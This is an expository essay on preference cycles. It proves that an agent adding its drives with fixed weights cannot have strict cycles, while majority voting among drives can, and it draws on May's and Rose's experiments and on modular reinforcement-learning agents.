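# Why adding up several internal drives never produces preference cycles

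## Drives, preference orders and cycles

A preference cycle is a closed chain of strict preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers and economists mostly discuss cycles as a failure of rationality. Some researchers also read them as evidence that an agent has several motives pulling in different directions. But a lack of cycles doesn't show that an agent has only one motive, because an agent that adds up the values of many motives with fixed weights never has cyclic preferences. Other ways of combining motives can produce cycles.

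### Preferences and cycles

An option is one of the things an agent can choose, such as a meal, a route or a job applicant, where choosing one means forgoing the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and rates one option relative to another. Calling an option "good" doesn't express a preference, because it rates that option alone.

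An agent strictly prefers A to B if it evaluates A as better, and is indifferent between them if it evaluates them as equal. It cannot strictly prefer A to B and B to A at once, but if it is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between B and A.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Her preferences are then incomplete, because she neither prefers one loss to the other nor judges them equal.

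Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. The full condition also covers indifference, requiring that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A coffee drinker might face a row of 1,000 cups, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between every pair of neighboring cups, but may well prefer the first cup to the last. Transitivity fails here, but only because of the indifferences. From here on, a preference cycle means a cycle with a strict preference at every link, so the coffee drinker does not have one.

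A ranking is consistent if it is complete and transitive. With finitely many options, an agent with a consistent ranking can list the options from best to worst, with ties where needed, and give each one a number so that higher always means preferred. No such numbers exist if the agent's preferences form a cycle.

Cycles also look costly. The standard argument is the "money pump", which the encyclopedia illustrates with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again and is 30 cents poorer. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, and a collector who notices the pattern might stop.

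### Forced choice

Researchers infer preferences from choices, usually with a forced choice test, in which the subject must pick one of two options and cannot declare a tie. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed students pairs of cards with gambles on them, asked which gamble they would rather play, and did not accept "either" as an answer. The same test works on a language model. In the prompt printed in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the model reads descriptions of two states of the world and must indicate which it would prefer by responding with only "A" or "B".

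A forced choice always produces a winner, even when the subject has no strict preference. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference from conflict, both of which the test records as an ordinary choice. A person asked whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, because she has no reason to favor either. If she is asked whether it should spare her mother or 1,000 other people, she is conflicted, because she has strong reasons on both sides and may have no way to settle between them.

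Repeating a choice reveals some of the information that a single answer hides. Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another only if they chose it more than half the time. An experimenter can sometimes read a language model's choice probabilities directly. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that is indifferent between two options and has no bias toward the first one should put half its choice probability on each label.

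If each pair of options is offered only once, forced choices can produce a cycle by chance. Suppose someone is indifferent among three options and chooses within each pair by tossing a fair coin. Two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A, and the reverse), so one pass through the pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence, and the cycles worth explaining are those that recur when the choices are repeated.

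### Several drives in one agent

A drive is an internal source of evaluation that ranks options or assigns them values. In the older literature, criteria, attributes or value dimensions play the same role. Someone comparing designs for a building may rank them one way on cost and another way on fire safety, but must choose one design. A combination rule is the procedure that turns the evaluations from several drives into one choice.

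Shard theory is a recent proposal of this many-drives kind. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it to explain how people, and AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, acquire their values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, describes human values as influences on decisions that past rewards have formed and that certain situations activate. Each such influence is a shard. A baby that has tasted sugar while drinking juice acquires a juice shard, which pushes it toward juice in similar situations. On the Alignment Forum's wiki, Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations" in neural networks, whether biological or artificial. LawrenceC, an outsider who summarized the theory in December 2022, contrasted it with models in which an agent maximizes a single utility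 function or contains several subagents that each maximize one. A shard can be much simpler than such a subagent and inactive most of the time. LawrenceC also noted that the theory had no very precise definition of a shard, no procedure for identifying an agent's shards, and no stated rule for combining their influence.

If nobody can identify an agent's drives by looking inside it, the obvious alternative is to look for cycles in its choices, since a single consistent ranking cannot directly produce one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) take this approach with language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They propose that a model's circular choices come from several orders, each consistent on its own, rather than from random noise around one underlying order, as earlier work had assumed. They claim only that models behave "as if" these orders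 existed, and make no claim about the mechanism. They base the idea on voting, where voters with consistent rankings can produce a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Pluralism, Intransitivity, Incoherence* (2009) traces the idea that one person might be like an electorate to Kenneth May, who argued in 1954 that a person responding to plural values will, given some further assumptions, have intransitive preferences. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) gives the example of a safety regulation that requires the manager of an industrial site to lead the staff in actively containing an emergency, to keep them on site while they are in no immediate danger, and to evacuate them once the danger is immediate. If a fire breaks out, the regulation favors monitoring it from a safe distance over evacuating. The duty to lead favors fighting the fire over monitoring it,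 and the danger to staff favors evacuating over fighting it, so the three rankings form a cycle.

Examples like this show that cycles and multiple criteria occur together, but they are poor evidence that combining the criteria causes the cycles. The manager's regulation never ranks all three actions on leadership alone or on safety alone, so there are no separate consistent rankings to combine. A well-known example in the Stanford entry has a related flaw. An agent chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 on the red ball, box 2 to box 3 on the green, and box 3 to box 1 on the blue, and is indifferent about every other comparison, which results in a cycle. But on the red balls alone, the agent prefers the first to the second and is indifferent between the third and either of them. The ranking by red balls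 was therefore intransitive before any combining began, as in the coffee drinker's case, and so were the rankings by green and blue balls.

A cleaner test starts with drives that are each consistent, so that any cycle has to come from the rule that combines them.

### Three drives and three options

A foraging animal might have three places to go, A, B and C, and three drives: food, safety and novelty. Each drive gives each place a value, and higher is better.

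| Option | Food | Safety | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Ranking, best first** | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |

A has the most food and is the most dangerous. B is safe and dull. C is new to the animal, reasonably safe, and has almost no food. Each column gives a complete and transitive ranking with no ties, so each drive is consistent on its own.

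Each option comes first on one drive, second on another and last on the third, so an observer who knew only the rankings in the bottom row of the table would have no reason to call any option the best. The numbers also give the size of each gap between options; on food, A leads B by 5 and C by 9. Some combination rules use these gaps, and others use only the order.

Using the sizes of the drives' values assumes that points of food and safety can be traded off against each other. A weighted sum makes this assumption explicit by multiplying each drive's value for an option by a fixed weight and adding the results. The weights set how much safety makes up for a lost point of food. A rule that uses only each drive's ranking of the options can avoid this assumption, but it treats a small advantage on one drive exactly like a large one.

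### Scoring and comparing

Tversky described two ways to compare options in a table like this one. A chooser can work "horizontally", adding up each option's row and then comparing the totals. With equal weights, A comes to 10 + 1 + 4 = 15 and B to 5 + 8 + 1 = 14, so A wins. Or the chooser can work "vertically", comparing the two options one column at a time. A is 5 ahead of B on food, 7 behind on safety and 3 ahead on novelty, which adds up to a lead of 1.

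The first procedure is a scoring rule. A scoring rule gives each option one number and ranks the option with the higher number first. A's number stays the same whether the alternative is B or C. The number need not be a sum; a rule that scores each place by its worst value is also a scoring rule. A comparison rule compares two options drive by drive and combines the results into a verdict on that pair. An option's margin over another is the amount by which it beats the other under a given rule, and is negative if it loses.

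Both procedures gave A a margin of 1 in the example because adding up the plain differences always gives the same result as subtracting one total from the other. A chooser can therefore compare options drive by drive and still, in effect, follow a scoring rule. But a comparison rule can also change the differences before combining them. It can count how many drives favor each option, ignore differences below a certain size, or give large differences more than their proportional weight. How well A does may then depend on which option it is compared with.

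Tversky gave several reasons to expect people to compare vertically, at least some of the time. Comparisons within one dimension use one unit, so it is easier to judge which of two applicants is more intelligent than to judge the combined value of an applicant's intelligence and emotional stability. Working vertically also allows shortcuts. A house buyer may decide that differences in style and location roughly cancel out, leaving only the question of whether the larger house is worth the extra money. The way options are presented also matters. Tversky expected voters to form an overall impression of each candidate if candidates appear separately and cover every issue, but to compare them issue by issue if the campaign hears every candidate on one issue before moving to the next. A forced choice presents two options side by side, which at least makes the vertical method available.

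An agent whose drives are each consistent can still be inconsistent overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, in an earlier version, reports a 1986 result by Steedman and Krause that no rule working from the separate rankings alone can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also produce a complete and transitive overall ranking. The result does not show which of the rules that people or machines might actually use produce cycles, and it does not cover rules that use the sizes of the values. The table above can be used to test which rules of either kind, those that use only rankings and those that use the sizes of the values, can turn these three consistent drives into a cycle, with the drives and their nine values held fixed while the rule changes.

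## An agent that adds up its drives

The weighted sum is the simplest rule to test first, and some artificial agents choose by it. They make good test cases because a programmer gave each agent several separate sources of value and wrote the code that adds them up, so nobody has to guess how many drives it has.

### Learning agents with several rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which actions bring more reward. Many such agents learn a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in its present situation, with distant rewards usually counting for less. A standard agent has a single reward, so each action has one Q-value, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value.

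Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the agent into subagents, each of which has its own reward and learns its own Q-values. Each subagent passes a Q-value for every possible action to a central arbitrator, which adds up the Q-values for each action and selects the action with the highest sum. They preferred this to designs in which each subagent only recommends an action, because a recommendation doesn't show how bad the second-best action would be.

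Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to bodily needs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent moves around a grid containing four resources, each concentrated around its own spot. It has four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, drains slowly, and rises when the agent moves to a place with the matching resource. Each level has its own neural network, which learns from a reward for bringing that level closer to its target. The agent adds the four networks' Q-values for each direction and moves in the direction with the highest total, except for occasional random moves.

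They compared this agent with a single network of about the same size that received one reward for all four levels. The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The modular agent did as well or better with almost no random moves, perhaps because each module, in steering the agent toward its own resource, takes it to places the other modules would not have led it. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, far above its target. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single network showed no clear recovery. The later journal paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), also found that modular agents coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew.

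The reward formulas may explain part of the second result. The single network's reward depends on the square root of the summed fourth powers of all four deviations from target. A level stuck at 20 has a deviation of 15, and 15 to the fourth power is 50,625, which dominates the sum. If another level is one point short, correcting it earns the single network a reward of about 0.002, while the module responsible for that level earns 1. So the two agents differed in their rewards as well as their number of networks.

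A review of the field, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the modules as sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action. The agent settles the competition by adding the modules' Q-values for each action. A module whose Q-values differ widely between two actions has a large effect on the difference between their totals, and one whose Q-values are nearly equal has almost none.

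*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePlanner, a more recent agent whose drives are closer to human values. It acts in a simulated household and has seven values, including hedonism, achievement and stewardship, adapted from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A fixed list of seven weights, one for each value, makes up the agent's "persona". To score a course of action, ValuePlanner multiplies the gain on each value by its weight and adds the results, so a designer can create a different personality by changing the weights. A language model proposes the agent's goals and has instructions to maximize this score. Anything proved about weighted sums applies to the score, but it applies to the agent's behavior only as far as the language model succeeds in maximizing that score.

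### Two proofs

Write v₁(x), v₂(x) and so on for the values that the drives give to option x, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the fixed weights. The option's total is

U(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x).

The agent prefers x to y if U(x) is greater than U(y), and is indifferent if they are equal.

The first proof uses only the fact that totals are numbers. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then U(A) > U(B) and U(B) > U(C), so U(A) > U(C) and the agent prefers A to C. To complete a cycle, it would have to prefer C to A, but U(C) can't be greater than U(A) when U(A) is greater than U(C). The same reasoning rules out longer cycles, since every step along the chain lowers the total and no number is lower than itself. Replacing "greater than" with "at least as great as" extends the proof to indifference.

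The second proof looks at margins, which here are differences between totals. Around the loop they add up to

[U(A) − U(B)] + [U(B) − U(C)] + [U(C) − U(A)] = 0,

because every total appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In a cycle, each option beats the next, so all three margins would have to be positive. Positive numbers cannot add up to zero.

The foraging animal shows where the zero comes from. With equal weights, these are the differences on each drive:

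| Comparison | Food | Safety | Novelty | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | −7 | 3 | 1 |
| B over C | 4 | 3 | −6 | 1 |
| C over A | −9 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| **Sum** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each drive's column sums to zero because the loop ends where it began, just as a walk that returns to its starting point has no net climb. Multiplying the columns by weights and adding them together preserves this, so the total around the loop is zero even though the three drives disagree about nearly everything.

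Changing the weights changes the ranking, sometimes completely:

| Weights (food, safety, novelty) | A | B | C | Ranking | Margins (A over B, B over C, C over A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 14 | 13 | A, B, C | 1, 1, −2 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 16 | 22 | 18 | B, C, A | −6, 4, 2 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 19 | 15 | 20 | C, A, B | 4, −5, 1 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 29 | 20 | 21 | A, C, B | 9, −1, −8 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 26 | 27 | 19 | B, A, C | −1, 8, −7 |
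| 1, 2, 2 | 20 | 23 | 25 | C, B, A | −3, −2, 5 |

Weights of 1 and 2 are enough to produce all six possible rankings without ties, including three that none of the drives has on its own. No choice of weights produces a cycle in either direction.

### What the proofs require

Both proofs use the same number for A when comparing it with B and with C, so the drives' values and the weights must stay fixed across all pairs. If A's safety depended on which place the animal was comparing it with, A would have two totals, and neither proof would work.

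This requirement is easy to misapply to an agent that acts over time. In ValuePlanner, reading a book adds to the value called enrichment only if the light is on, and cleaning an already clean table adds little, so the same action can have different values on different occasions. Zhang and colleagues require that the same trajectory, meaning the full sequence of situations and actions, always receive the same score. Preferences among trajectories then cannot form a cycle, even though an observer who recorded only the actions might see the agent choose reading over cleaning one evening and cleaning over reading the next.

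The Q-values of the agent with four bodily needs similarly depend on how depleted each level is, so a test for cycles has to present all the pairs in the same bodily state. It also has to use a network that has stopped learning, since training changes the Q-values. In some designs, the weights themselves vary. In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), an action's value is a weighted sum of component values, and the weights depend on the situation and the goal. The proofs apply for one situation and one goal, because the weights are then constant, but the proofs don't cover choices made under different weights.

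The proofs work for any number of drives, and the weights don't have to be positive. For example, an animal that dislikes novelty might give novelty a weight of −1 and the other two drives a weight of 1. The totals for A, B and C are then 7, 12 and −1, so the animal ranks them B, A, C.

The values don't have to be added, because Tversky pointed out that the first proof works for any model that gives each option a single scale value and prefers the higher one. Multiplying the animal's three values gives A and B 40 each and C 35. Scoring each place by its worst value gives all three places a score of 1. Both rules give each place a single score, so neither can produce a strict cycle. The square root in the single network's reward doesn't create cycles either, because in any one state that network also has one Q-value per action. It is as free of cycles as the agent with four modules, so a test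 for cycles could not distinguish them.

### Ties and random errors

The product and worst-value rules both produced ties, which a forced choice hides. The second proof shows when these hidden ties can lead the test to record a cycle. Suppose the agent makes no random errors but has to pick a winner when two totals are equal. Each margin in a recorded cycle must then be positive or zero. Since the margins around a loop add up to zero, they must all be zero, which means every option in the loop has exactly the same total.

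Under the product rule, A and B tie but both beat C, so no way of breaking the tie produces a cycle. Under the worst-value rule, all three places tie, so an agent that breaks ties by tossing a coin will sometimes produce a cycle by chance. An agent that breaks ties by taking the first option shown could produce the same cycle every time, if the experimenter always showed A before B, B before C and C before A. Swapping the order within each pair would show that the cycle comes from the order in which the options are shown.

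Random errors can produce a cycle even without ties. Many learning agents occasionally pick the worse option, and do so more often when the margin is small. Under one common formula, the logistic curve, an agent picks the better option 73% of the time when the margin is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. The animal with equal weights would then produce a cycle in about 13% of single passes through the three pairs. Half of these cycles would run from A to B to C and back to A, and half would run the other way, because the margins around the loop sum to zero.

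These cycles disappear when each choice is repeated many times. If the chance of choosing one option over another rises with the difference between their totals, the option with the higher total wins more than half the time, so majorities over many trials follow the ranking. Tversky noted that such a chooser also meets a stricter condition. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. In the example, A beats C 88% of the time.

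### Consistent rankings that are wrong

An agent can have a consistent ranking and still choose badly. In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) give an example with two steps and two kinds of juice. Going left leads to the largest amount of the first juice, and going right leads to the largest amount of the second. If both juices matter equally, the correct values are 3.5 for left and 4.5 for right. An agent that learns a separate Q-value for each juice and adds them gets 5 for both directions, so it goes left half the time.

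The error arises because each module learns as if it will control every later step. The Q-value for each juice is calculated as if the agent will go on to collect that juice, but the agent cannot collect both. Russell and Zimdars had already found that separate Q-learning makes the whole agent suboptimal. They proposed using an algorithm called Sarsa instead, so that each subagent learns from the action the whole agent takes next. According to Mahajan and Seymour, the agents with bodily needs used separate Q-learning.

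*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, describes a stranger case in a grid containing cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure. An agent whose modules learned separately stood directly below the best treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, but the gold module's estimate for hitting the wall still included gold the agent might collect later, so the total for hitting the wall counted both the treasure and the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues fixed this by updating every module on the assumption that the agent would next take the action with the highest combined total. They proved that this leads to correct values for agents that store their values in a table.

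The agent at the wall still had one total for each action, so its preferences among actions were transitive. Mahajan and Seymour propose combining the modules with a soft maximum, which gives the most influence to the module with the highest value. For certain combinations of rewards, this yields the correct values and removes the error. It also gives each action a single score, so it produces no cycles either.

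### Gambles and Harsanyi's theorem

Adding up drives also works for gambles. A gamble's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the animal can take a path that leads to A or C with equal chance. On average the path gives 5.5 for food, 3 for safety and 5.5 for novelty, which makes 14. Averaging the totals of A and C, 15 and 13, also gives 14. The result is always the same whether one averages over outcomes first or adds up drives first. A weighted sum of expected utilities is therefore an expected utility, and the agent ranks gambles as consistently as it ranks certain options. In this example, it is indifferent between the path and B, whose total is also 14.

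In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result in the other direction. He was writing about the members of a society, but drives can take the place of people. Suppose that each drive ranks gambles by expected utility and that the whole agent does too. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever every drive is. Then the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the drives' utilities, plus a constant. If the agent also prefers any gamble that some drive prefers and no drive opposes, all the weights can be positive.

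So for an agent that meets these conditions, adding is the only way to combine its drives. An agent that combines them differently must break one of the conditions, but it won't necessarily have cycles. For example, an animal might score each gamble by the lowest of its average values on the three drives. It gives A and C a score of 1 each but gives the path with an equal chance of either a score of 3, so it would rather toss a coin between A and C than have either for certain. No one who maximizes expected utility could prefer a gamble to both of its prizes. But the animal's preferences contain no cycle, because each gamble has a single score and the animal prefers the higher one.

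### What the total hides

A total contains almost no information about the parts that produced it. The animal's totals of 15, 14 and 13 could come from its three drives. They could also come from a single drive that values the places at 15, 14 and 13, or from three quite different drives:

| Option | Warmth | Shade | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 100 | −86 | 14 |
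| C | 20 | −3 | −4 | 13 |

The numbers for warmth and shade are arbitrary, and those for company make up the difference. This works for any totals and any number of drives. Given a total U and a set of nonzero weights, one can fill in every drive but the last however one likes and then set

vₙ(x) = [U(x) − w₁v₁(x) − … − wₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁(x)] / wₙ.

Even an observer who knew the exact totals, which is far more than choices reveal, could not recover the drives or count them.

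Engineers can also choose how to divide a reward into parts. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, train a two-armed robot with a reward made of several terms, such as looking at objects, keeping a bag close and sweeping up trash. They mention in a footnote that any reward function can be written as a sum of component functions. Juozapaitis and colleagues list five reward types for a game about landing a spacecraft, then split the fifth into four, making eight types without changing the total reward. The number of drives therefore depends on how finely the designers divided the reward, even when they wrote the drives down themselves.

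Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the parts separate so that people can understand an agent's choices. In a racing game, the total alone wouldn't show whether a car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Their method lists the difference between two actions on each reward type, then finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the animal's choice of A over B, the disadvantage is 7 points of safety. Neither the 5 points of food nor the 3 of novelty outweighs that alone, so the explanation needs both. The method requires access to the values inside the agent.

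### Drives without a common scale

A reasonable objection is that drives may have no common scale on which to add them. Dulberg and colleagues say it is unclear whether the brain uses a common currency to trade off different needs. Their agent avoids the problem because its four modules all have the same reward formula, target and starting level. ValuePlanner uses weights to set the exchange rates between drives. Both solutions depend on a designer, which an animal doesn't have.

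Preferences between gambles can show how large one gap in value is compared with another within the same drive, but not how a point of food compares with a point of safety. For example, the food drive on its own would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of A and a 5/9 chance of C, since both have an expected value of 5. Doubling every safety value would leave the safety drive's own preferences unchanged, including those between gambles. But with equal weights, it would change the animal's overall ranking from A, B, C to B, C, A, just as doubling the weight on safety did. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning unless the drives share a common unit.

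The objection is about whether an agent can add its drives in a meaningful way, and doesn't affect what follows if it does. The proofs don't assume that the weights are fair or sensible. If evolution or training fixed arbitrary exchange rates between the drives, an agent that added its drives at those rates would still have a ranking, though perhaps a strange one.

An agent that doesn't add its drives' values needs another rule for choosing actions. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) give a simulated robot separate modules for seeking reward and avoiding punishment. While gathering experience, the robot uses each module's values to assign a probability to every action, then picks an action at random from a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. Another possible rule is a majority vote among the drives, which uses only how each drive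 ranks the options. Neither rule is a weighted sum of the drives' values, so the proof for weighted sums doesn't cover them.

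## May's students: giving each criterion one vote

A majority vote among drives needs no common scale, because the agent prefers whichever of two options more drives favor. Kenneth May, a mathematician at Carleton College, thought that people sometimes choose this way. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he supported his argument about plural values with a small experiment.

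### Three marriage partners

May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe the three candidates like this:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

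As Moscati (2004) recounts in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, each student compared the candidates in pairs, at different times, and never saw all three together. May did not allow ties. Seventeen students (27%) chose in a cycle, always A over B, B over C and C over A. According to May, they chose whichever candidate was better on two of the three criteria. A is more intelligent and richer than B, B is more intelligent and better looking than C, and C is better looking and richer than A. Of the 45 students who chose consistently, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence.

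The 27% is weak evidence by itself, because students choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The direction of the cycles is much better evidence. Coin tossers would cycle equally often in both directions, so the chance that all 17 cycles would go in the direction May's explanation requires is about 1 in 131,000.

Slips are a more serious rival explanation. A student who ranks the candidates by intelligence alone needs only one slip, choosing C over A, to produce May's cycle, but two slips to produce the reverse. The same is true of a student who goes by looks or wealth alone. If such a student slips with probability e on every pair, the chance of May's cycle is e(1 − e)², which is at most 4/27, so even if all 62 students were like this, we would expect at most about nine cycles. To get 17, slips would probably have to be more common on the one pair where both of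 the other criteria favor the other candidate, and a student swayed by those two criteria is already letting them outvote the first. May's data also fit students who judged each pair by a single criterion picked at random, since two of the three criteria favor the cycle's choice in every pair.

### A vote among the foraging animal's drives

The foraging animal's drives rank its three places exactly as May's criteria rank the candidates, with food in the role of intelligence, safety in the role of looks and novelty in the role of wealth. If each drive has one vote, counted as 1 for the first place named and −1 for the second, the result is a cycle:

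| Comparison | Food | Safety | Novelty | Margin in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

This is Condorcet's paradox within a single agent. The paradox has been known since the 18th century as a problem for electorates. Every drive is consistent, and only the rule for combining them has changed, not the nine values.

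A vote records the direction of a difference but not its size. On food, the differences around the loop are 5, 4 and −9, which add up to zero, as they always do. The votes are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1 because the drop of 9 counts only as much as each smaller gain. Any drive that ranks three options without ties has two steps in one direction around the loop and one in the other, so its votes add up to either 1 or −1. The argument that margins around a loop sum to zero therefore fails, and all three margins can be positive at once.

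Requiring a larger majority doesn't prevent cycles if there are enough options. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who compares options on 12 equally important dimensions and finds one option ahead on 11 of them. With 12 options, choosing the one that is ahead on 11 dimensions can produce a cycle, even though it seems very reasonable. Suppose the first drive ranks the options from 1 to 12, the second ranks them from 2 to 12 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and ends with 1 and 2, and so on. Each option then beats the next on 11 of the 12 drives, and option 12 beats option 1 on 11 as well.

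### Giving some drives more votes

Weighting the drives does little to prevent cycles if the weights multiply votes instead of values. In the foraging example, A beats B unless safety outweighs food and novelty together. B beats C unless novelty outweighs the other two, and C beats A unless food does. So the cycle remains as long as every drive has less than half the total weight.

| Weights (food, safety, novelty) | Adding weighted values | Counting weighted votes |
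|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | A, B, C | cycle |
| 2, 2, 1 | B, A, C | cycle |
| 1, 2, 2 | C, B, A | cycle |
| 49, 49, 2 | B, A, C | cycle |
| 3, 1, 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 1, 3, 1 | B, C, A | B, C, A |

With weights of 49, 49 and 2, novelty has as much influence on the vote as food or safety, because any two drives outvote the third. If one drive has more than half the weight, it wins every comparison, so the agent's ranking is the same as that drive's. If a drive has exactly half, one of the three comparisons is a tie.

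Voting, unlike adding, is also sensitive to how finely the drives are divided. If the food drive were split into separate drives for energy, water and salt, and all three ranked the places A, B, C, food would have three votes out of five and the cycle would disappear. People's choices seem to depend on such divisions too. *The majority rule in individual decision making* (2006) reports four studies. In two of them, splitting or regrouping the criteria changed people's choices by changing which option appeared to win on most criteria. In the other two, people's use of the majority rule depended on how they had to respond and how the information was laid out, much as Tversky had expected of comparison rules in general.

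Two drives cannot produce a strict cycle by voting. With equal votes, one option beats another only if both drives favor it. If both favor A over B and B over C, both also favor A over C, so C cannot beat A. With unequal votes, the heavier drive decides every choice. But two drives with equal votes often tie. If the animal had only the food and safety drives, both would favor B over C, but they would split on the other two pairs. If the animal settled those pairs by tossing a coin, its choices would form May's cycle a quarter of the time.

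### How often a vote cycles

May picked an arrangement of criteria that produces a cycle, but most arrangements don't. A drive can rank three options in six ways, so three drives can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. For the majority to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each of these three margins must be at least one vote, so they must add up to at least 3. Each drive adds either 1 or −1 to that sum, so all three must add 1, and only the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B do so. If two drives had the same ranking, they would outvote the third on every pair, so each drive must have a different one of these rankings. There are six ways to assign them, and another six ways to produce the reverse cycle. Cycles therefore occur in 12 of the 216 arrangements, or 1 in 18.

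If every ranking is equally likely and the drives are independent, the chance rises from 5.6% with three drives to 6.9% with five, and levels off at about 8.8% with very many. In the limit, the three margins follow a normal distribution in which each pair has a correlation of −1/3, and the chance that all three have the same sign is

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

An agent that always let its drives vote could look consistent for a long time. With three independent drives, it would have a ranking on 17 of every 18 randomly drawn sets of three options. Real drives are unlikely to be independent, and drives that mostly agree will produce fewer cycles.

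The economist Duncan Black found that an odd number of drives with equal votes never produces a cycle if their rankings are single-peaked. This means the options can be arranged in a line so that each drive ranks one option highest and ranks the others lower the farther they are from it on either side. Temperatures are an example, since a drive that ranks 20 degrees highest will usually rank 25 above 30.

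With three options in the line, single-peakedness means that no drive ranks the middle one last. In any cycle, one of the end options beats the middle one. The drives that prefer this end option to the middle one must rank the other end last, because they can't rank the middle last. These drives are a majority, so the first end option also beats the other end, and there is no cycle. The animal's drives fail the condition because each place is last on one of them: C on food, A on safety and B on novelty. If A and B exchanged their novelty values, B would never be last, and the vote would rank the places B, C, A.

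### Papandreou's tickets and Rose's crimes

May presented his experiment at a meeting of the Econometric Society in Chicago in December 1952. In the same session, the economist Andreas Papandreou reported a test that found no evidence against transitivity. He defined transitivity by how often people choose one option over another. If someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they should choose x over z at least as often as y over z.

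According to Moscati, Papandreou gave 18 students choices between bundles of four tickets. Each bundle combined two of ten activities, such as a basketball game and a symphony concert, with the tickets split three and one, two and two, or one and three. The students made 135 choices in each of six sittings over two and a half weeks. The 45 pairs of activities and 18 students gave 810 cases. Papandreou could not reject transitivity in at least 704 of them, or 87%, and could reject it in at most 101. The statistical properties of his test were unknown, so he had no exact cutoff for rejection, but he thought the evidence was overwhelming.

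Moscati sees no conflict between the two experiments because they tested different versions of transitivity. The options also differed, which matters at least as much. Papandreou's three bundles lie along a line from mostly basketball to mostly music. A taste for basketball favors one end, a taste for music favors the other, and a taste for variety favors the even mix in the middle. None of these tastes ranks the even mix last, so the rankings are single-peaked and a student who counted votes among them would have transitive preferences. Papandreou's test could hardly have found the cycles May was looking for.

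The sociologist Arnold Rose made a more direct challenge. In *A Study of Irrational Judgments* (1957), he had 74 students compare 13 types of crime in pairs, picking the more serious one each time, again with no ties. Two months later he retested them. Moscati counts 341 cycles in the first test and 336 in the second, with only three students producing none. More than 90% of the cycles in the first test did not recur in the second, and Rose attributed these to carelessness. The rest involved crimes that the students had placed close together in an earlier ranking, so he concluded that the students had been indifferent between them and had picked at random.

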